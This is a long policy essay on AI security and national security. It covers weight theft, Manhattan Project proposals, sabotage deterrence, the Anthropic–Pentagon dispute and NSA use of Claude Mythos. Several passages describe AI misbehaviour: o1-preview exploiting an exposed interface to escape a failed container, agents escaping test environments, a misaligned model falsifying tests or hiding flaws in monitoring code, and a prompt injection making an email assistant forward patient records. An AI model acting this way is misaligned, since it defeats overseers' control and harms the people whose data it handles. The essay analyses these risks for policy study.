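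How much security reduces outside scrutiny depends on what a company guards. If it protects only the weights, outsiders can still test the model through an interface that prevents copying, though researchers who study a model's internal workings would need closer access. Guarding methods and ideas reduces scrutiny more, because the company has to control what its employees say and publish. A sensible compromise would be strict security for weights and narrow secrecy about ideas, with explicit exceptions for safety findings. That would leave developers more exposed to losing their algorithms, which the Harris brothers consider a serious risk.

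### When the threat comes from the model

RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insiders, but only human ones. The study covers the theft of weights but not the integrity of the model, meaning whether someone has tampered with it or whether it behaves as intended.

Some of the same defenses would work against a misaligned model. A cap on outgoing data would slow a model that tried to copy its own weights to an outside server, just as it would slow a spy. The brothers describe a test in which OpenAI's o1-preview was supposed to retrieve a piece of text from a software container that failed to start. The model found an interface that the testers had left exposed and used it to start a new container that printed the text. Closing the interface would have blocked this shortcut for a hacker as well as for the model. The agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 also exploited gaps in security.

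However, a model can do damage without its weights leaving the company. Insiders at one company told the brothers in February 2025 that AI already wrote as much as half of its code. A misaligned model with that job could hide a flaw in a monitoring program or falsify a test result. Preventing this requires people to check the model's work, and a company could meet all of RAND's standards for weight storage without doing so.

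Harris and Harris do want such checks. They write that control problems and security problems "aren't separable", partly because a spy who corrupts the training data could plant a hidden weakness in the model. They propose an official with authority over development who would judge the risk of losing control. But they mention in a footnote that a national project might choose to loosen containment so that an AI system could support offensive cyber operations. The agency's wish to use the model would then conflict with the measures meant to contain it.

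### Whether the technology itself is secure

Some security practitioners were studying attacks on machine learning years before most safety advocates did. They object that "AI security" has come to mean keeping Chinese spies out of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and they are more worried about the systems those companies sell.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to sort its email. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions to forward patient records, and the assistant obeys. The attacker didn't steal the model's weights, so storing them at level 5 would not have helped. Engineers can usually patch an ordinary software flaw, but a model's tendency to follow planted instructions comes from its training, so the company may have to retrain the model, restrict what it can do, or accept some risk. In securitization terms, a focus on theft changes the thing to be protected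 from the people who depend on AI to the company that makes it.

RAND's study leaves out most attacks of this kind, including poisoned training data, because they are unlikely to help anyone steal weights. That limit is reasonable for one study, but policymakers who adopted it as their definition of AI security would neglect many threats. The government has not defined AI security so narrowly. The American testing center has published work on agent hijacking, and the Action Plan calls for helping operators of critical infrastructure protect their AI systems from hackers. The practitioners' criticism applies better to safety advocates who regard such attacks as an ordinary business problem.

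The practitioners also recall the 1990s, when governments treated strong encryption as a security threat and sought special access to encrypted data. Criminals could have exploited any weakness built in to provide that access. The practitioners fear that officials who see AI as a strategic asset will make similar demands.

Even advocates who care only about protecting AI companies have reason to pay attention to attacks on AI assistants. Harris and Harris list the coding assistants that AI researchers use among the possible ways into a company. An attacker who can plant instructions in a document that such an assistant reads may gain the access of a trusted employee without recruiting one.

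## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a national AI project, and five months later a congressional commission recommended one. The government had not started one when the Harris brothers wrote about securing such a project in 2025. Some critics conclude that safety advocates helped start a state race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by talking about national security. The dates fit that account, but China hawks had wanted a technology race for years.

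### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In "Situational Awareness," published on June 4, 2024, soon after the company fired him, he predicted AGI by 2027. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) objected that the prediction depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

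In *The Project*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the government will take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people want it to. He compares this change to the spring of 2020, when American officials went from dismissing COVID-19 to shutting down the country within weeks. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. Roosevelt's uranium committee at first gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 and ignored a British report for months before the full effort began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects Washington to recognize the urgency when an AI system helps beginners make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself, or when Chinese spies are discovered inside a leading company.

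He expects the companies to "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government, rather than be nationalized in the ordinary way. They would work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Because Congress did not know about the original project, he suggests that the Senate confirm the new one's key officials. The United States would pool its work with other democracies and offer all other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

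Aschenbrenner considers security almost a sufficient reason for a government project. He doubts that any private company could protect a model that Chinese intelligence had made its top target. He also expects superintelligence to make the American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and thinks such a weapon should not be left to a chief executive, who might use it to overthrow the government. He argues that laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the military for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was probably referring to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and reinstated him within days.

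Aschenbrenner's other reason is safety. A merged project would have no American competitors, so it could use part of its lead over China for safety work. That would provide the domestic coordination that export controls don't, but only if the people in charge wanted to pause. The Army did not stop work on the atomic bomb when Germany surrendered. Aschenbrenner also admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent.

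One of his shocks arguably occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The leading companies were still competing with one another in late 2026, so a frightening incident has not yet been enough to produce a merger, though his forecast runs to 2028.

### The Commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that Congress created to monitor the security effects of trade with China, sent its *2024 Report to Congress* to congressional leaders on November 19, 2024. The first recommendation in the technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), asks for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies,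 and that it direct the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of all others.

The recommendation includes no measures for controlling an AGI system or protecting it from theft. The Commission also defined AGI in two ways, as systems "as good as or better than" people at all kinds of thinking and as systems that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. Because the two definitions differ, an official could not use them to tell when the program had succeeded.

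Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The report contains no evidence of this and mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States build it. The evidence it cites is about China's AI industry, including the State Council's 2017 plan for AI, an estimate that state-led investment in semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014, and a target of raising national computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025.

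Much of the other evidence shows China behind. According to the USCC, Chinese companies were about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Industry insiders told *The New York Times* that Chinese models trailed American ones by at least a year, and Alibaba's chairman said two years. Censorship also burdened Chinese companies, which had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether their models gave politically safe answers. However, some analysts thought that by June 2024 two Chinese models had matched GPT-4 by some measures. The Commission also acknowledged that American export controls had helped speed up the development of China's chip industry, although it credited the same controls with protecting the American lead.

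Congress has not created the program. The closest it came was the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI, whose job is to study the subject.

### The Genesis Mission

The Trump administration adopted the comparison in 2025 for a project to apply AI to scientific research. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called AI the next Manhattan Project. On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which it described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform. Researchers will use the platform to train AI models for science and to run AI agents that test hypotheses, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The order describes a race for "global technology dominance" but does not make AGI a goal. OpenAI,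 Anthropic and Google were among the companies that signed up as partners that December.

Energy Department officials did not need safety advocates to suggest comparing the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, since the department inherited that project's laboratories. The mission is mainly a federal science program, and private companies continue to build and own the frontier models, so it is weak evidence of a state race to AGI. The comparison may still do harm abroad, because Chinese planners who read the executive order cannot be sure how much of it is promotional.

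### Tracing the Commission's idea

The wording of the two proposals suggests that the Commission may have borrowed from Aschenbrenner. Both made AGI the goal, compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, and expected private companies to do the work under government contracts. But others had already made the comparison. Altman reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had a Manhattan Project for human-level AI, and people at Open Philanthropy had warned the Harris brothers against provoking an American one. The Commission also left out much of what was distinctive in Aschenbrenner's version, including the protection against spies, the time for safety work and the offer to other countries, though it shared his urgency.

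The Commission gives a different account, saying that the chapter draws on consultations with experts, open source research and a hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). Helberg and fellow commissioner Michael Wessel chaired the hearing on February 1, 2024, four months before "Situational Awareness" appeared. One witness came from CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded. This links the Commission to AI safety money, but CSET's testimony was about Chinese investment, institutions and AI regulation.

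CSET's researchers also gave the Commission reasons to doubt China's strength. The chapter quotes their finding that most of the government funds Beijing uses to steer investment "fail to live up to their ambitions". It also cites an article in which Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former OpenAI board member, and two colleagues argued that a heavily publicized Chinese model was less impressive than its size suggested.

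Personal ties provide little support for the critics. Helberg was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon, and had published *The Wires of War*, a book about a technological struggle with China, in 2021. He later joined Trump's State Department. Aschenbrenner's essay reached people close to Trump, including his daughter Ivanka, who shared it online, but that does not show that any commissioner relied on it.

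The rest of the chapter is the best guide to what the Commission would have done without talk of AGI. The Commission recommends that the government take part in every stage of quantum technology, from research to sales. It also recommends large federal investments in biotechnology, and legislation to restrict or ban advanced humanoid robots from Chinese-controlled companies. Safety advocates had not campaigned for a quantum race. Commissioners who wanted federal programs to beat China in these fields would very probably have wanted one for AI as well.

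People who expected AGI soon, both company executives and safety advocates, probably influenced the choice of AGI as the target. An ordinary AI program might have paid for chips and research without a defined end point, but a program to "acquire" AGI has one, which gives a rival that takes the program seriously a reason to get there first.

### Futerman's critique and the reply

Gideon Futerman, who writes about catastrophic risk, made the securitization argument in his essay *Against Aschenbrenner*. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" in "Situational Awareness" and six of "humanity". Aschenbrenner says he is mainly describing what will happen, but Futerman answers that such a forecast changes events if officials believe it. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to cost so much that Congress will have to appropriate trillions. Futerman infers that a government would spend that much only if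 it put the project above nearly everything else. He argues that without the security framing, AGI would arrive later and a pause would be easier.

He also sees a contradiction in the plan to build a lead and then use it for safety, because the government would have to treat AI as a matter of national survival and then stop doing so once it was ahead. His examples of how hard this is include the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials believed they were behind when they were actually ahead.

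The usual reply is that AI's military and economic value would have produced the same race. Private spending on ever larger data centers supports this reply and weakens Futerman's claim that only securitization could fund AGI. Aschenbrenner also argues that if a government project is coming anyway, starting early leaves time to secure the companies and organize oversight. This argument holds only if the project is inevitable.

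The reply explains why the United States and China compete over AI, but it explains less well why a commission chose a state program to acquire AGI over licensing, safety requirements or talks with China, all of which other advisers had proposed. Security rhetoric probably influenced that choice more than it influenced the competition. Safety advocates were only some of the people using this rhetoric, and many of them opposed the project. Aschenbrenner is a borderline example of a safety advocate, since he had worked on controlling superintelligence but wrote as if a Chinese victory were at least as dangerous as losing control of it.

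### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Futerman then argued against the race on its supporters' own assumptions. The paper begins by assuming that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and act to ensure their own survival. If either assumption is false, there is less reason to hurry.

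If the first country to build advanced AI could overpower a nuclear state, and China knew this, China would see an approaching American breakthrough as a threat to its existence. It would have reason to sabotage the project or attack before it was finished. The system might also overpower its operators, and haste would leave them less time to prevent that. If they kept control, a few Americans would hold power that courts and elections might be unable to check, although protecting democracy was one of the reasons for wanting to win. Aschenbrenner trusts the military chain of command to check that power, but Katzke and Futerman think it would be too great for existing checks.

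How convincing this argument is depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of the system. The hawk described earlier valued winning the race alone at 5 and mutual restraint at 4, so he would race however much he trusted the other side. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the winner has a 30% chance of losing control, an outcome worth 0. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, less than mutual restraint. The two are equal when the chance is 20%. If it is 5%, winning is worth 4.75 and the hawk still races. Two officials can therefore agree entirely about China but disagree about racing because they estimate the risk of losing control differently. None of the American security documents compared earlier contains such an estimate.

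Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer restraint if it were confident that the other was also holding back. They therefore want the United States to put its effort into verifiable agreements. A hawk could object that China may not recognize the danger until it is too late to interfere, but if China does not see superintelligence coming, it is not racing to build it, and the United States has less reason to race. Verification is a more serious difficulty, because inspectors would have to detect a secret project. In 1946, negotiators failed to agree on inspections for nuclear weapons.

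### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which came out of the partnership between safety advocates and the national security community, also opposes a Manhattan Project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. Security framing can therefore be used to argue against a state race as well as for one.

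Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state close to a monopoly on superintelligence would frighten its rivals, because it might either dominate them or lose control of the system. Rivals would act before either happened, and could corrupt a training run with a cyberattack, damage a power supply or, as a last resort, bomb a data center. Large data centers are easy to find and hard to defend, so a government that bid for dominance should expect to fail. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the major AI powers. They argue that a huge secret project in the desert would soon be discovered and would invite sabotage.

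The strategy recommends that governments keep the standoff stable by making clear how they would respond to provocations, building data centers away from cities, and accepting some inspection. It also recommends keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and strengthening the American economy and military.

Critics object that the nuclear comparison is misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, and each side can see when an attack has happened. Under MAIM, a government has to act before its rival finishes, which encourages it to act early on poor information. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments cannot watch AI progress well enough for MAIM to work. They might miss a breakthrough that came from better algorithms, or attack over one that had not happened.

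In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that sabotage would be reliable enough to deter anyone. The cheap attack that a former soldier described to the Harris brothers supports the premise that data centers are fragile. But an attack might delay a developer much less if it keeps copies of its work at other sites. Bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war that the policy is meant to prevent.

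Defenders of deterrence through sabotage can answer that nuclear deterrence survived false alarms and vague red lines, and that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone publishes a theory of it. Governments probably will consider spying and cyberattacks regardless. But if sabotage becomes an accepted way to keep AI safe, security agencies will have a reason to plant tools in rivals' data centers well before any crisis, and those rivals will struggle to tell the preparations from an attack.

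### What race talk does

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about race rhetoric six years before Aschenbrenner's essay. Their *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) separates the risks of a real race from the risks of the rhetoric. They argued that even if nobody is racing, the rhetoric can make governments more secretive and discourage open discussion of safety, and may start a race. They did not measure these effects, but they urged researchers and officials to describe AI as a shared project for everyone's benefit.

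Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). In an experiment on framing, different groups read a nationalist message about staying ahead of China, a warning about the risk of war, or an appeal to common humanity. Participants then rated two policies, spending more on military AI to avoid falling behind China and working hard to cooperate with China. The question about each policy also mentioned its downside. On average, participants slightly favored both policies, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, so many evidently saw no conflict between racing and cooperating.

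Later polling also gives little sign that voters would punish a government for being careful. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down.

Politicians use the race argument more readily. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes supporters warning that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, so the argument has limits in Congress too. The article also reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This weakens the warning, because American developers faced few federal restrictions during that period.

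These studies provide little evidence about the people who would decide to race. A better experiment would give officials the same facts about a rival's AI program, use the word "race" in only half of the briefings, and ask how long they would delay a new system to finish testing it.

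## Anthropic, the Pentagon and the NSA

No government project builds frontier models, so the Pentagon has to buy them from private companies, which can attach conditions or refuse to sell. Anthropic insisted on two conditions, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and barred it from defense work. Within weeks, reporters learned that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's most powerful model.

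### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of their relationship with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company for up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

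In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. An agency might, for example, lawfully buy location records on millions of people, which would be of limited use until AI combined them into a profile of each person. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

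On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon held that Congress, the courts and elected officials set the limits on military force, and that a supplier should not add its own. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer said a company may decline the government's business but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

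Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January, an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir executive about Claude's part in the operation, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*. Amodei assured the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use. A commander could still reasonably worry about a supplier that might ask such questions during an operation.

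Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal supply chain risk determination followed on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing that "we are very close here".

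### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Lin suspended the government's measures in her case on March 26. On April 8 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to do the same in the other case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of having a court manage military procurement during a war. The final rulings in the two cases also differed.

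| | District court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Required, and Anthropic had none | Not required |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| No hearing beforehand | Violated due process | Acceptable, since Anthropic could object afterwards |
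| Winner | Anthropic | Government, by two votes to one |

The government's case before Lin depended on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later gave up that claim, because Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, and Michael's reasons for distrust included the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics.

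Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington. The law in that case covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority decided Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. The judges pointed out that Claude had refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Those researchers had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had since worked to fix the problem. The judges also cited the dispute over the overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as finding it reasonable to worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

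Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the words around it, and that Congress had wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. In an analysis written soon after the designation, Lawfare argued that the government had real reasons to doubt Claude's reliability as a product but had exceeded its legal authority.

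The two courts explained the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon had done business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety and broke with it only over a contract term. The dates partly support this, because Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, although the press had been covering the dispute since January. But a contract dispute does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop a shipbuilder from using Claude in its payroll office. Retaliation better explains that wider ban, which was at issue in Lin's case. The evidence suggests that the Pentagon dropped Claude over the contract and added the other penalties to make an example of the company.

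Security institutions have had trouble with misalignment because it involves no enemy. The D.C. Circuit accepted that an AI system can threaten national security even when nobody means harm, but the danger it recognized was a model that refuses an order. Developers stop models from helping with biological weapons by using the same kind of training that can cause such refusals. Mondaq (2026) concludes that ordinary safety training and limits on use can now count as manipulation if they might disrupt a government system. The judges found Hegseth's fear reasonable but did not find that safety training is dangerous. The fear has some basis because the Pentagon's tests of each model before use can miss a rare refusal, much as they can miss deception.

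Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that reaches every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Anthropic had issued those warnings to get governments to take AI seriously, and its opponents used them to argue for giving the government more power over the company.

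On November 18 the government asked the court to deny the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive branch.

For now, Lin's order blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts. In September, Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that the move to other models was nearly complete. The Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply the ban broadly, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), published in mid-October.

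Unlike Oppenheimer after he lost his clearance, Anthropic had other customers and could sue. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller company might have had much less protection. Still, clearances, contracts and praise from users did not give Anthropic enough influence to keep two restrictions that the Pentagon had accepted until the fall of 2025.

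### Mythos at the NSA

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, while both lawsuits were pending. It considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release and gave access to about 40 organizations, mainly so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Axios reported that month, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was among these organizations. One of the sources said that others in the Pentagon were also using Mythos. Axios could not determine how the NSA was using the model. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

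According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the Financial Times reported in June that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, helping staff use Mythos and adapt it for offensive cyber operations. The newspaper's sources, described only as people familiar with the arrangement, expected the model to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China and Iran. They did not know whether the engineers took part in live operations or only customized the model and taught others to use it.

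According to the court record, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies about Mythos, gave government partners access, and helped secure critical software at no charge to national security customers. The government did not dispute any of this. Lin also mentioned the NSA's use of the model, but she cited news reports and made no finding. The claim that the NSA has Mythos is fairly well supported, since two news organizations reported it separately and nobody has denied it. The claim about offensive work depends on the Financial Times' unnamed sources, but it is plausible because Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work already permitted offensive cyber operations.

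Those terms also weaken the charge that the NSA misled Anthropic, because the company's red lines had never included hacking foreign governments. The public description of Mythos did change between April and June. Anthropic had introduced the model as a tool for defenders, but if the Financial Times is right, within about two months the NSA was using it for attacks with help from Anthropic's engineers.

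The reported arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's position in court. Hegseth had allowed up to six months to phase out Claude, which would cover systems already in use, but Mythos was a new model. Lin asked why the government would seek to work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk, and the government submitted no evidence to explain why.

### Why defensive work turns to offense

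Suppose a mail server sets aside memory for each message based on the length the sender reports. If the server never checks that length, a sender can understate it, and the extra text will overwrite other parts of the program. A model looking for flaws would find the missing check and write a message that crashes the server, because engineers receive many false alarms and want proof that a flaw is real. Engineers use that message to fix the flaw, but an attacker can keep modifying it until the overflow runs his own commands.

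Nearly all the difficult work comes before that choice. An engineer who adapts Mythos to search the NSA's own routers for flaws has also adapted it to search the same brand of router in Beijing. Even a repair can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not yet updated. The biodefense researchers who modified germs to test vaccines faced a similar problem, but they had to make the dangerous germs first, whereas a flaw in widely used software is already on millions of machines.

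The NSA protects the government's classified networks and breaks into foreign ones, so the people there who decide whether to repair or exploit a security flaw work for an agency that does both. Its director also leads Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the defensive staff to a separate agency. The NSA instead merged the two sides in 2016. In 2019 it created a new cybersecurity directorate, but kept it inside the agency.

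Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer at Cyber Command, is responsible for bringing AI into both defensive and offensive operations, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). He told a conference that the point of the military is, at some scale, "to be less secure and a little bit more dangerous". He ruled out releasing a hacking tool with no human in control, and said existing rules protecting hospitals and schools would apply to AI. He also wanted systems that could run any model, even one made in China. Axios reported that the NSA had access to Mythos at that point, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps civilian agencies and companies defend themselves, did not. Officials were still negotiating access, so the gap may have been temporary.

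Classification makes a change from defense to offense hard to see, even for the supplier. Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov, its version for national security users. A monitor assigns each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic doesn't receive the scores and the monitor can't stop the model. Anthropic's limits on use are only promises in a contract. If the NSA runs Mythos on similar terms, Anthropic would learn of its use in an attack mainly from company engineers inside the agency, and secrecy rules would probably forbid them to tell most of their colleagues. A safety team at the company could therefore spend months preparing a defensive tool and be unable to check how officials used it.

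### EternalBlue

The best-documented example of what can follow is EternalBlue, a program the NSA wrote to exploit a flaw in Windows file sharing. Former employees later told *The Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years and gathered a great deal of valuable intelligence. During that time Microsoft did not know about the flaw, and every Windows user was exposed to anyone else who found it.

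Someone then stole the program. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017, and a month later a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. In May North Korean hackers built it into WannaCry, which locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to turn patients away. In June Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to the White House. Many victims of both attacks had not installed Microsoft's patch, so they share some of the blame. But they would have had years to install it if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

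The NSA built EternalBlue for spying, so it is not an example of a defensive project that went wrong. It is evidence of how an agency responsible for both spying and defense treats a flaw it could report, and of who is harmed when the agency loses control of its tools.

The government's procedure for these decisions is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An agency that learns of an unknown flaw submits it to a board of intelligence, military and civilian officials, who weigh its value for spying against the danger to the public. The NSA provides the board's secretariat. The White House published the rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own internal review. It did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them. The figure would include a flaw like the one behind EternalBlue,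 which the NSA reported after years of use.

Keeping a software flaw secret makes the most sense when nobody else is likely to find it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 such flaws and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used different data that year and estimated 15% to 20%.

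Both estimates come from a time when people did most of the searching. If several countries run models as capable as Mythos on the same software, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which strengthens the case for reporting them quickly. Speed also strains the review procedure, because a board of officials can discuss a few dozen flaws a year and a model might find that many in an afternoon.

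### Whether to help

Defenders of the arrangement say that democracies need good hacking tools. China and Russia break into American networks whatever Anthropic does, and the Financial Times' sources said that the NSA wanted an early advantage before its adversaries had similar models. Safety advocates should also welcome some spying, since a government that can see into a rival's data centers can better check whether the rival is keeping an agreement on AI. The argument is strongest for quiet intelligence gathering and weaker for sabotage. It is also weaker for keeping flaws secret in software that Americans use, because that leaves Americans exposed.

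The other defense is that refusing the work only passes it to a less careful company. Much of the record supports this. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026), a senior official said that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to drop their ordinary safeguards for Pentagon work. OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract within hours of the break with Anthropic, and by September the Pentagon was moving its classified work elsewhere.

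But a replacement is not always as good. Hegseth himself credited Claude with "exquisite capabilities", and after the designation Michael was still negotiating and the NSA reportedly still wanted Mythos. When the supplier with the best product refuses, it delays the buyer until other suppliers catch up. Refusal can also affect the terms that others accept. After a public backlash, OpenAI added safety clauses to its contract, and the Pentagon agreed to them. Amodei dismissed the safeguards that OpenAI had announced as "safety theater", so it is unclear how much the Pentagon gave up. The argument that a competitor would sign instead could also justify any contract that a competitor might accept.

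A company could help the NSA on the condition that every flaw its model finds goes to the review board, and that the government publishes how many flaws it reports and how many it keeps secret. That would let outsiders judge whether a tool sold for defense was mainly used for attack, without revealing any particular operation. Officials could object that a private company was again setting terms for national security work. Since September 25, they could also cite the condition as a supply chain risk if the company trained its model to enforce it.

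## The NSA and the review of new models in 2026

In the spring of 2026 the NSA was a customer for Anthropic's most powerful model, which it reportedly wanted for breaking into foreign networks. On June 2 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which has the NSA's director decide which new AI models are so good at hacking that the government should examine them before release.

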